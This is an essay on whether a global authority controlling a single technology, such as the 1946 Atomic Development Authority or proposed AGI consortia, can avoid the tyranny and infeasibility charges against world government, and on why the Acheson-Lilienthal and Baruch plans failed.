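# Global authorities that control a single technology: can they avoid the problems of world government?

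## What is a single-technology authority, and which charges is it meant to escape?

A single-technology authority is a global body with the final say over one technology and no general power over states or people. The United States proposed one in 1946, the Atomic Development Authority, which would have owned and run all dangerous atomic activity worldwide. Governments have discussed the idea since then but have never set up such a body. Recent plans for controlling advanced artificial intelligence include similar designs. They are appealing because they are meant to give the protection against one great danger that a world government might give, without creating a world government.

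J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, helped to draft the American plan. He wrote in *Atomic Explosives* (1946) that the plan would set up a "world government" "in the field of atomic energy". In that field, states would renounce their sovereignty, no state would hold a legal veto, and international law would apply. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the New York Times Magazine carried the same statement that June. Oppenheimer agreed that lasting peace required a full world government, but he doubted that anyone could build one directly, so he proposed starting with a single field.

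### Final authority over everything, and over one thing

Sovereignty is final authority over a territory and its people on all matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* identifies three parts of this definition. A sovereign has a right to command, not just the force to make people obey. Its authority is supreme, unlike that of a police chief, who answers to someone higher. It covers everyone who lives inside certain borders. Ford (1998), in *Sovereignty*, adds the traditional view that this authority must be absolute, perpetual and indivisible, so nobody can attach conditions to it, lend it for a time or divide it among several bodies.

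A single-technology authority divides sovereignty by taking one subject away from every state and leaving each state the rest. Similar divisions already exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many members of the European Union decide their own defence but no longer govern their own currency or trade policy. Some scholars, including Alan James, insist that a state either has sovereignty or lacks it. That dispute is partly about words, but there is also a practical difficulty, because somebody has to decide where the authority's remit ends. If a government and the authority disagree about whether a certain laboratory falls within that remit, letting the authority decide allows it to expand its own power, while letting the government decide allows it to narrow the remit until nothing is left.

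### The tyranny charge

Critics of world government object that it is unworkable, undesirable or unnecessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). Anyone who proposes a global authority over a dangerous technology already thinks something of the kind is necessary, so they have to answer the other two charges, that it is unworkable and that it is undesirable. The tyranny charge is that a world authority could become oppressive, with no outside rival or refuge left to check it.

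Immanuel Kant gave this charge its classic form in "Perpetual Peace" (1795). He preferred a world of separate states, despite its constant danger of war, to one in which a single power had absorbed the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that this leads to "a soulless despotism", which finally decays into anarchy. He recommended instead a voluntary federation in which states would keep their freedom and accept no common ruler.

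Scholars disagree about whether Kant objected only to a world state created by force, which matters for a body that states would create by treaty. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he did, and so would not object to one founded on consent. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence, and that he judged a state despotic by how it governs now. On Fang's reading, a world state risks despotism for two reasons. Its business would be so remote from ordinary life that people would stop arguing about it in public, and its rulers, with no foreign competitors, would have no reason to leave their subjects the freedom on which trade and industry depend.

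A single-technology authority would avoid most or all of the loss of competition, since states would still compete in everything else. It would do little to avoid the charge of remoteness, because few citizens hold even their own governments to account on reactor design or computer chips, let alone a global agency. It could also be despotic by Kant's definition, which, as Fang explains, applies to a government when the same people make the laws and carry them out. An authority that both wrote the rules for a technology and ran the plants would meet that definition within its own field, however small.

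The economist Bryan Caplan made a modern version of the charge in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended so soon. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died, but Caplan denies that this happened because their systems had proved unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Succession was the weak point because new leaders lost faith in the system, largely because, as high officials, they could see better than most that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

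A totalitarian regime can try to shut out comparison with life abroad, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it stops borrowing ideas, falls behind its neighbours, and may become so weak that they can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better way of life to look at, and it could stagnate indefinitely without falling behind anyone.

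Caplan estimated, while admitting he was guessing, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. The individual estimates are too speculative to rely on. The 250-fold difference between the last two is more useful because it shows how much his argument depends on there being countries outside the totalitarian state. He has little historical evidence for this, and concedes that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as basically one observation.

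The lack of outsiders may also make it harder for a world ruler to become a despot. When Caplan previewed his chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader named Herb Kahler objected that a world ruler would have no foreign enemy to blame, and that would-be despots usually need one to justify extraordinary powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, objected in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that he worried about what it might become.

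Rivals and comparisons matter mostly to rulers, but the outside world also gives the people they govern somewhere to go. The leading objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet."

A single-technology authority seems to escape all of these charges. About two hundred states would still exist, a dissident could still cross a border, and an official could still notice that people in neighbouring countries live better. But no country would be outside the authority's control of that one technology, so a scientist it barred from atomic research could not take up the work elsewhere.

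Caplan, who opposes world government, also doubts that the authority's field would stay small. He imagines a "Global Environmental Protection Agency" with real power to do its job. Because environmental policy touches most of the economy, the agency would end up running much of what member states had regarded as their domestic business, and it could in time become a political union. He thinks the agency would make that outcome substantially more likely, though not inevitable. Oppenheimer, who favored world government, had expected much the same growth and welcomed it, describing the atomic authority as "a commitment that, once made in one field, can be extended to others". Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he objects that people who announce doom have usually been wrong.

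### The infeasibility charge

The infeasibility charge has two parts: strong states will not accept a world authority, and nobody can make them obey it.

The part about consent is at least as old as Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him on an eighteenth-century plan for a European federation, which he thought perfectly rational but hopeless. He argued that the princes of Europe would never agree to it, so only a revolution could bring it about, and the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. In the twentieth century, James Burnham held that a world state could come only from imperial conquest. Oppenheimer accepted this framing, writing that only conquest or a partial renunciation of sovereignty could make an international authority possible in a world of sovereign states. He put his hopes in renunciation and wanted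 to ask for no more of it than the job required.

Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, saw compulsion as the problem. In May 1946 he met the team that was about to present the American plan to the United Nations and that wanted stronger means of enforcement. According to Global Governance Forum, he told them that nations could promise to go to war together against a violator, which he thought meant little, or they could have a world government, which he thought was not worth a "damned thing". He later gave as his reason that a government works when about 95% of the people accept it and stops working when 20% will not go along, as the British had found in Ireland, Palestine and India.

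It is hard to answer both parts of the charge, consent and compulsion, at once. A treaty mild enough for a great power to sign will probably not stop that power from breaking it later. Great powers have good reason to refuse a body strong enough to stop them, and such a body would also bring back the charge of tyranny. Limiting the authority to one technology helps with consent, because states give up less control. It is much less clear that the limit helps with compulsion, because forcing a nuclear-armed country to close a laboratory takes about as much force as making it do anything else it has resolved not to do.

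Some theorists reject these charges even against a full world government. Koenig-Archibugi (2025) does so in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*. Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes further and calls a world state inevitable, partly because technology keeps making war more destructive. If they are right, there is less reason to limit an authority to a single technology, because a full world government would not bring the troubles that the limit is meant to avoid.

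### Four ways to be narrow

An authority can be narrow in its subject, its powers, whom it acts on, or how long it lasts. People who call an authority narrow usually mean that its subject is narrow, but a body that is narrow in one respect may be very broad in another.

A single subject can cover a great deal. Albert Einstein supported a world government confined to security and the few internal conditions in a country that could lead to war. He wanted it to have sole control of all offensive weapons. This is nominally one subject, but a state that gave up control of it would lose much of what people ordinarily mean by sovereignty.

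An authority's powers are what it may do within its remit: own, license, inspect, forbid or punish. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, covers nearly the same subject as the 1946 plan but has far smaller powers. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in that plan would have owned and operated the dangerous plants itself. Under the agency, governments and companies own the reactors, and inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. If inspectors find a violation, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members may veto action.

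Authorities also differ in whether they deal only with governments or act directly on individuals. Oppenheimer agreed with those who said that no ban on weapons would work unless international law applied to citizens, as American federal law applies to the citizens of the separate states. There is a good argument for this, since a court can punish a smuggler without starting a war, but it cannot imprison a whole country. The drawback is that even an authority with a very narrow subject can intrude on people's homes. The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes and disagrees with, imagined international inspectors searching a private freezer for anthrax and asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers or over their lives.

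The traditional sovereign is perpetual, but an authority could have a fixed term or last only while its members wanted it. Oppenheimer expected the atomic authority to be fragile because any nation could refuse to ratify its charter, and once it existed, a nation that withdrew or broke the conditions would end it. Members would have no veto within the authority, but every important member would keep something like a veto over its existence. This is a real safeguard against tyranny, but also a serious weakness in a body meant to stop a determined state from building a bomb, because that state is the one most likely to leave.

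### Narrow purpose, narrow powers?

The whole idea depends on whether an authority with a narrow purpose needs only narrow powers.

Oppenheimer thought that inspection alone would not be enough to control atomic energy. He doubted that an authority limited to inspection could find people with the skill and endurance for such a "dreary, sterile, and repressive job". He also argued that once nations ran their own atomic industries, inspectors could not keep up with the technical complications. The same uranium served for power and for bombs, and power plants could make bomb material if necessary. He concluded that the authority had to do the dangerous work itself, and that having useful work to do would also attract good staff. But he opposed giving it atomic weapons, because they would kill the innocent along with the guilty and a stockpile would tempt some nation to seize it. He also warned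 against too complete a monopoly, and thought that others could operate certain safer reactors under international control. His case for broad powers rests on particular facts about uranium, so an authority over another technology might need fewer powers, or more.

The newer proposals concern two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Some plans call for an AGI consortium, a joint project of several governments that in certain versions would be the only one allowed. Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is more abstract and does not depend on any one technology. In its minimal form, it would enforce a few background conditions, such as preventing catastrophe, and otherwise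 leave people alone. Unlike the atomic authority's reactors and bombs, which have a limited range of uses, an AGI consortium's technology would by definition be useful for nearly every kind of intellectual work, including governing. Limiting the consortium to one technology would therefore restrain it less than the same limit would have restrained the owner of the world's uranium, which bears directly on both charges.

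## How was the Atomic Development Authority meant to work?

A board of five consultants to the US State Department drew up the plan for the Atomic Development Authority. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, chaired the board. Oppenheimer sat on it with executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The five visited the wartime atomic plants, argued for about seven weeks and delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* in March 1946. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, whose committee had appointed the board. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled in the report that the problem had daunted them so much at first that they meant only to list the options.

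The board called its plan a place to begin and left matters such as payment for the world's uranium mines to later negotiators. It was clear, though, that once the plan was fully working, no country would legally own an atomic weapon, the material for one, or a plant that could make that material.

### Why inspectors were not enough

In 1945, many people first thought of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check that nobody was making one. The board started from the same idea but unanimously rejected it.

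Part of the trouble was that the materials for a bomb can also fuel a power station. A bomb needs either uranium 235, a rare form of uranium that a plant must separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. If a treaty banned only weapons, a country could lawfully mine uranium, refine it and run reactors, and so openly take most of the steps towards a bomb. Inspectors could confirm that a reactor was doing what its owners had declared, but they would have to take the government's word for where the plutonium would go the next year.

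The board concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspectors would have to watch every stage on every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium 235, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board thought that Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and that some governments were bound to obstruct, bribe or threaten the inspectors, or be accused of it.

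Like Oppenheimer, the rest of the board doubted that an inspectorate that only policed could attract able staff. Barnard and colleagues compared it to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, and contrasted it with the young airlines, which drew good staff because the business was growing. An inspectorate that did no research would also fall behind, because inspectors cannot look for a device whose principle they have never heard of.

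The board gave most weight to rivalry between countries. If countries ran their own atomic industries, each would watch its neighbours build plants that could make bomb material. A government that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start its own secret programme. The board thought inspectors could not overcome this, however skilled they were, and that a system relying on them alone would destroy itself.

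Later history supports only some of that prediction about governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nationally owned plants for decades, so such a system can survive. But it has worked alongside a treaty that let five countries keep their bombs, which is much less than the board asked for. It also hasn't stopped every country that wanted a bomb from getting one.

### What the Authority would own and do

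The Authority's first task would be to take control of the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium matters most because it is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, the process of splitting atoms that both bombs and reactors depend on. Thorium cannot do this alone, but it can be turned into bomb material with enough uranium to start the process, so the board included it in case some uranium escaped the Authority's control. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit, and it alone would mine the ore, refine it and keep the stockpile. Its geologists would keep surveying and would always have the right to return to a region when new knowledge made that worthwhile. The board hoped they would need less access as they ruled areas out, because experts believed that rich deposits formed only under very unusual geological conditions. Prospectors later found uranium in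 places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

The Authority would also build and run the separation plants and the large reactors that make plutonium, and would take over the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The board thought these were perhaps the most dangerous operations, because they produce the explosive material itself. The reactors would also produce a lot of heat, which could generate electricity, but an international body that sold electricity inside a country would soon become involved in its economy. The board therefore suggested handing the energy to the host government at the plant, as electricity or steam, and letting that government decide how to distribute and use it.

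The Authority would do research on mining, reactor design and even atomic explosives. The board reasoned that only the best-informed organisation could tell which activities were dangerous, and that if somebody discovered a new route to a bomb, the Authority should be the first to know. Oppenheimer (1947) told a United Nations committee, in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, that the Authority might need to study which materials could explode and how, but he saw hardly any reason except war to study fuses or ways of delivering a bomb. He thought one or two laboratories "poking around" would be enough for explosives research, and that they might go a decade without an idea worth testing.

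The rest of the organisation would be large. Oppenheimer guessed that a flourishing Authority might employ a tenth of the world's physicists and chemists and a twentieth of its chemical and mining engineers. It would have about half a dozen big laboratories, all completely open to outside scientists. He wanted no secrets, even about explosives, partly because he doubted that an international staff could keep any.

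Countries could run less dangerous reactors under licence from the Authority. Small ones would be used for research or to make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and power stations would follow in a few years. The Authority would approve each design and lease out the fuel, first "denaturing" it to make it hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing is not in fact possible. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, its staff would have a right of entry under the lease. The licensed stations could never replace the Authority's own plants, because only dangerous plants could make fuel for the licensed stations. The board calculated that every kilowatt from a licensed station would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant, so roughly half of any large atomic power industry would be an international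 monopoly.

The board listed inspection last among the Authority's functions because it expected most inspection to happen through the others. An Authority engineer visiting a licensed power station to give advice would see far more than a policeman would. The board planned no large-scale inspection except of raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which might then ask the government to let inspectors in. The board suggested this only as one possible method that needed more study. A government with a hidden plant would have every reason to refuse, though refusing would at least alarm its neighbours.

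### The operation and not the motive

A rule about what counts as a violation connects these functions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal."

Under the board's plan, any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to a private stock of thorium, a separation plant or a plutonium reactor. Under a treaty that banned only weapons, the mine would be legal until somebody proved that its ore was going into a bomb. With the board's plan, inspectors would not have to work out a government's intentions, and they would have their evidence at the start of a process that takes years to produce a weapon.

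In his 1947 testimony, Oppenheimer wanted to tie the rule even more closely to physical things. He disagreed with an American working paper that would have forbidden bomb design work itself, because he saw no way to stop generals from "brooding about targets". He would have banned only activities that need a significant quantity of nuclear fuel, because a competent Authority would know where all the fuel was.

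A total ban on uranium mining would make violations just as easy to recognize as international ownership would, because any mine would break the ban, and it would require no Authority to run lawful mines. Oppenheimer had conceded in 1946 that inspectors might conceivably be able to police such a ban, though he doubted it. The board objected that a total ban would throw away the benefits of atomic energy and that attempts to suppress inquiry always fail. International ownership was therefore a way to keep violations easy to recognize without giving up reactors. Governments would have had to wait a long time for the energy, because Oppenheimer estimated that atomic power was thirty to fifty years from adding much to the world's supply.

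A drawback of the rule is that it treats a small company with a harmless use for uranium the same way as a government planning a war, so other countries would have to decide how seriously to take a minor breach. The board reduced this problem by having the Authority supply the few existing commercial users. But the rule can only establish that a violation has happened, and other governments would still have to agree on how to respond.

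### From the mine to the bomb

A member government that wanted to build bombs in secret would first need ore. The Authority's geologists would probably know the country's deposits better than the government did, so they would look first at the good ones. The government could mine a poor deposit that they had dismissed, but it would have to dig and process much more rock for the same amount of uranium. It would also need a refinery, which would be illegal too.

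The government would then have to produce the explosive material. The uranium separation plants of 1946 were very large and used huge amounts of electricity. The Authority would constantly deal with national power industries as both producer and licensor, and the board wanted it to use those contacts to learn about the power such plants need. If the government chose plutonium instead, it would have to hide a large reactor and a second plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel.

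The last step, designing and assembling the weapon, is probably the easiest to hide because it needs far less space and power than the earlier steps. But by then the government would have had to hide a mine, a refinery and at least one major plant, along with all the people who worked in them. The board accepted that camouflage or a remote site could make any one operation much harder to find, but it relied on the whole chain being too long to conceal.

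The board made this claim more strongly in some places than in others. It wrote in its chapter on the Authority's functions that a programme big enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide". Earlier in the report, it had said that the effort was vast but not necessarily impossible to conceal, and that safeguards could reduce the danger. The earlier version is easier to defend. The board also admitted that no law of nature required separation plants to be so big, and a smaller process would remove one of the best clues.

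A government that wanted bombs could take fuel from a licensed power station instead of opening a mine. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the government would have to shut the station down, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, reverse the denaturing and build a weapons plant. The board thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs. Seizing the Authority's own plants would be faster.

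### Why seizing a plant would gain little

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them. The board thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". Instead, the board relied on the charter to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations in what it called a strategic balance. A government that seized those on its own soil would then know that its rivals had similar ones on theirs.

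*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a year or more would pass between a seizure and the production of enough atomic weapons to significantly affect a war. It gave no calculation for this figure, and the published version omitted some facts for security reasons. To keep the delay long, the Authority would hold as little bomb-ready material as it sensibly could and design its plants to be hard to convert to bomb-making.

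The balance works by letting other countries cancel most of an aggressor's head start. If one country seized its plants in January and needed a year to arm, rivals that took over equally good plants on their own soil in February would be armed about a month after it. The aggressor's lead would be only as long as its rivals took to respond, and meanwhile they would have most of a year to stop it by other means, including ordinary war. The board thought it very important that a seizure would be unmistakable, because it wanted the public to react as well as governments.

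This could fail in several ways. A country with no plant on its territory would have to rely on allies that had one. Governments might also spend months arguing about whether a seizure meant war. The year is also the time needed to build a significant number of weapons, and a government that wanted only to threaten a city might settle for fewer, which it could build sooner.

The balance would also have spread the capacity to make bombs. In 1946 only the United States had plants like Hanford and Oak Ridge. The plan called for similar plants in other countries, including those that feared the United States. If the plan had later collapsed, several countries would have been about a year from a useful arsenal. The board knew this and accepted it as necessary to reassure other nations, whose only protection from American bombs at the time was American goodwill or secret programmes of their own.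 The board also expected the American monopoly to end anyway.

The balance partly answers the objection that nobody can compel a great power. The Authority would not need to, because its job would be to give early warning and keep any violator from getting far ahead. Other states would have to supply the force. This resembles the promise of joint war against a violator, which Acheson thought meant little, although under the board's plan those states would at least have clear evidence and time to prepare.

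### Limits on the Authority

The board wanted the Authority to have exclusive control only over dangerous activities. A monopoly on all of atomic energy, it wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, would be "hard to live under", and the whole scheme could in time lose its support as resentment grew. The board counted an activity as dangerous only if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material of the right quality and quantity, and making the weapon. Using radioactive tracers to follow a chemical through the body solves none of these, so hospitals and laboratories could use them freely. The Authority could also work in safe fields, but it could not keep others out. The board hoped that contact with outside experts would keep the Authority from becoming inbred and over-centralised.

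The line between safe and dangerous activities would sometimes have to move, and whoever moved it would be changing the Authority's remit. The board proposed to write the clear cases into the charter. Of the remaining questions, some would need the approval of individual nations, some would go to a United Nations organ, and some the Authority could settle itself, but the board did not say which were which. This left open who would decide the limits of the Authority's remit, which is a large gap in the protection against tyranny.

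The board wanted some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority in the way that committees of the American Congress control the budgets of government agencies and investigate their conduct. The Security Council's veto would have made it an awkward choice, since Oppenheimer was saying publicly that atomic control could not work if a veto could halt it. The board also wanted the Authority to have staff from many countries and wanted nations to be thoroughly informed about its work at all times, but ordinary citizens would have had no direct say in how it was staffed, run or overseen.

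### How narrow was it?

The Authority would deal only with two metals and what people could make from them. It would leave ordinary weapons, armies and the rest of industry alone. But the board wanted the safeguards to extend to any other materials that turned out to be usable for bombs.

Its powers within that subject were very broad. It would own, operate, license and inspect, and it would be the world's only lawful miner of uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the plan, as some people understood it, would have bound states more tightly and intruded more on their own soil than any obligation in the United Nations Charter, and that no one proposed anything similar for any other weapon in the 1940s. But the Authority would have no army, no bombs and no power to punish a government. It is hard to picture a body that could not defend a single mine by force as a tyrant over a great power, even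 if it owned the world's uranium. A small country that depended on it for fuel, or for permission to build a power station, might still have seen it as one.

The Authority would act partly on governments and partly on private parties. It would issue licences and leases to governments, which would deal with their own companies and universities. But its prohibitions would cover private as well as national efforts, and it would employ people and own land inside its member countries. The board did not explain who would try a private citizen caught mining uranium.

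The board gave the Authority no fixed term, and any important member could in practice end it by leaving. Unlike most founders of institutions, the board planned in detail for failure. It required any acceptable plan to leave a country like the United States relatively secure if the plan broke down. The location of the plants therefore mattered a great deal, because if a government left, it and its rivals would each keep whatever the Authority had built on their territory.

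## Why did the atomic plan fail?

The United States put its plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and by the end of the year the negotiations had effectively failed. Much of the argument was about what each country would give up and when, which the board of consultants had left open. The United States had a few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so almost any timetable would favour one of them.

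### The transition

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the start of the timetable. The Authority would begin by surveying and taking over uranium and thorium, on which all its later work depended, and would set up laboratories early on. Governments would have to negotiate the rest, including when the United States would hand over its ore, its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its stock of explosive material, its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and the bombs themselves. The board thought this schedule might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect how well the plan worked once it was running.

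The United States would also release its secrets in stages. Negotiators would get some theoretical facts at once. The Authority would get practical knowledge of each field when it began work there, and might get the details of weapons last. The board admitted that early disclosures could save a rival bomb programme a year or so, though they might save it no time.

To reassure Americans, the board pointed out that the United States would have atomic plants on its soil throughout the transition, so it would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. Soviet officials could draw the same conclusion, which gave them reason to worry. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the plan also gave no date by which the United States would stop making bombs.

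### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written and already published. He kept most of it but made changes, which he announced on 14 June 1946 in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

Baruch's main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He listed five offences, ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. He suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. He also proposed that no Security Council veto should protect a country that broke the atomic rules.

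The board had deliberately said nothing about enforcement. According to OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, the board did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. It had left governments to decide how to respond to violations, but Baruch wanted them to commit to punishment in advance. The plan still dealt only with atomic energy, but it now included powers to punish individuals as well as states.

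Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. But abolishing the veto probably would not have made punishment any surer. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, all thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council had voted. A vote might have mattered more if the violator were a small country with a great power protecting it. Baruch was therefore asking the Soviet Union to give up its main legal protection against a hostile majority for a small gain in enforcement.

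He also weakened the Authority's control over mining. Zaidi and Dafoe say that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer. It says the Authority should bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", with different arrangements for different deposits. If private companies had run some of the mines, the board's "red light" would have stopped working there, and inspectors would have had to check each company's permissions and track its ore.

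### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, answered five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Countries would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees would then work out how to share scientific information and how to check that countries complied. The Security Council would remain in charge, and the veto would stay.

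Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" because it obscured the basic issue of inspection, in a telegram home in the summer of 1946 (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). The criticism was fair, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had designed a way to check whether other countries were building them. Later that summer, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report in Papers Past.

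The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were more substantial than the Soviet alternative. One objection was that the Authority would intrude on the Soviet economy. The Soviet state planned its own mining and electricity supply, and under the plan a foreign-staffed body would have run uranium mines and large power-producing reactors on its territory. The host government would have distributed the energy, but the Authority would still have decided where to build the plants and which licences to grant.

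Soviet officials also expected the Americans and their allies to dominate any such body. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that it would be "in reality, probably… American". The early debates gave him reason to think so. On the day Gromyko presented his treaty, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in support of Baruch's plan or its principles, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

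The third objection was to the order of steps. Baruch had promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working and governments had agreed on punishments. Before that, the Soviet Union would have to let the Authority survey its uranium. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted in the early stages and then left, having given up little.

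### Two years of votes

The negotiations took place in the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In the autumn of 1946 its scientific committee reported that it found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The committee had not considered whether governments would agree to such control. The Soviet representative complained that the committee's information was incomplete, since most of it came from the United States.

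The Soviet position did move a little. Skobeltsyn warned his superiors in October that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The veto would presumably have covered these bodies too. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin's attention to detail does not mean that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

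On 30 December the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko objected that the report did not place control firmly under the Security Council, that it in effect rewrote the Charter by removing the veto, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. According to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission itself would decide when each stage of the transition was complete under the report. This is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet Union, since ten of the Commission's twelve members had just sided with the United States.

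Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, traces the plan's last years. The Security Council sent the first report back to the Commission. The Soviet Union then proposed twelve amendments, which the Commission rejected. In September 1947 the Soviet Union voted against a second report instead of abstaining. The Commission declared an impasse in its third report, in May 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed all three reports in the Security Council. In the autumn the General Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the Commission's work that November.

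### Competing explanations

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Their account of the Soviet side is less certain than that of the American side, because historians have had less material on it.

There is good evidence that Stalin was determined to have the bomb. He started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and nothing suggests that he considered stopping it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb. But Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up America's bombs. Soviet determination is therefore hard to treat as a separate cause, because it rested partly on an accurate reading of American policy.

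American leaders were reluctant to lose their lead. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and many officials saw the bomb as a substitute for those troops. They also expected the lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. Officials who believed him had little reason to make painful concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real compromise, and that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

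Mistrust made all this worse. News of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946, and the two countries were already quarrelling over Iran and eastern Europe. This helps to explain why American support for the plan faded so quickly after the State Department commissioned it that winter. It explains less about Stalin, who had started his atomic programme before most of these quarrels.

The dispute over the veto probably embittered the negotiations more than it affected their outcome. It took up much of the debate, and two of Gromyko's three objections in December concerned the Security Council's powers. Baruch had told the American public so often that his demand about the veto was essential that he would have found it hard to back down. But if he had dropped it, the Soviet Union would still have faced foreign-run mines and an American stockpile, and Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

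The design's intrusiveness was a deeper problem, and one of its designers recognised it before Baruch changed anything. On 5 April 1946 Oppenheimer discussed the board's report with members of Baruch's delegation, including the banker John Hancock. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", but still favoured making an "honorable proposal" to find out whether the Soviet leaders had the will to cooperate. The memorandum is Hancock's summary, and he distrusted scientists' judgement in politics, so the exact wording may not be Oppenheimer's. But it is strong evidence against the view that Baruch ruined a plan the Soviet Union would otherwise have accepted.

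The Soviet system depended on secrecy, but Soviet leaders also had a military reason to keep foreigners out. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have shown it where to drop its bombs. Soviet leaders had some grounds to fear an attack, since American generals, including Curtis LeMay, and several prominent journalists argued for a preventive war. One practical obstacle to such a war was that American planners knew too little about Soviet atomic sites to choose targets. The Authority's first task, a survey of uranium, would have supplied some of that information.

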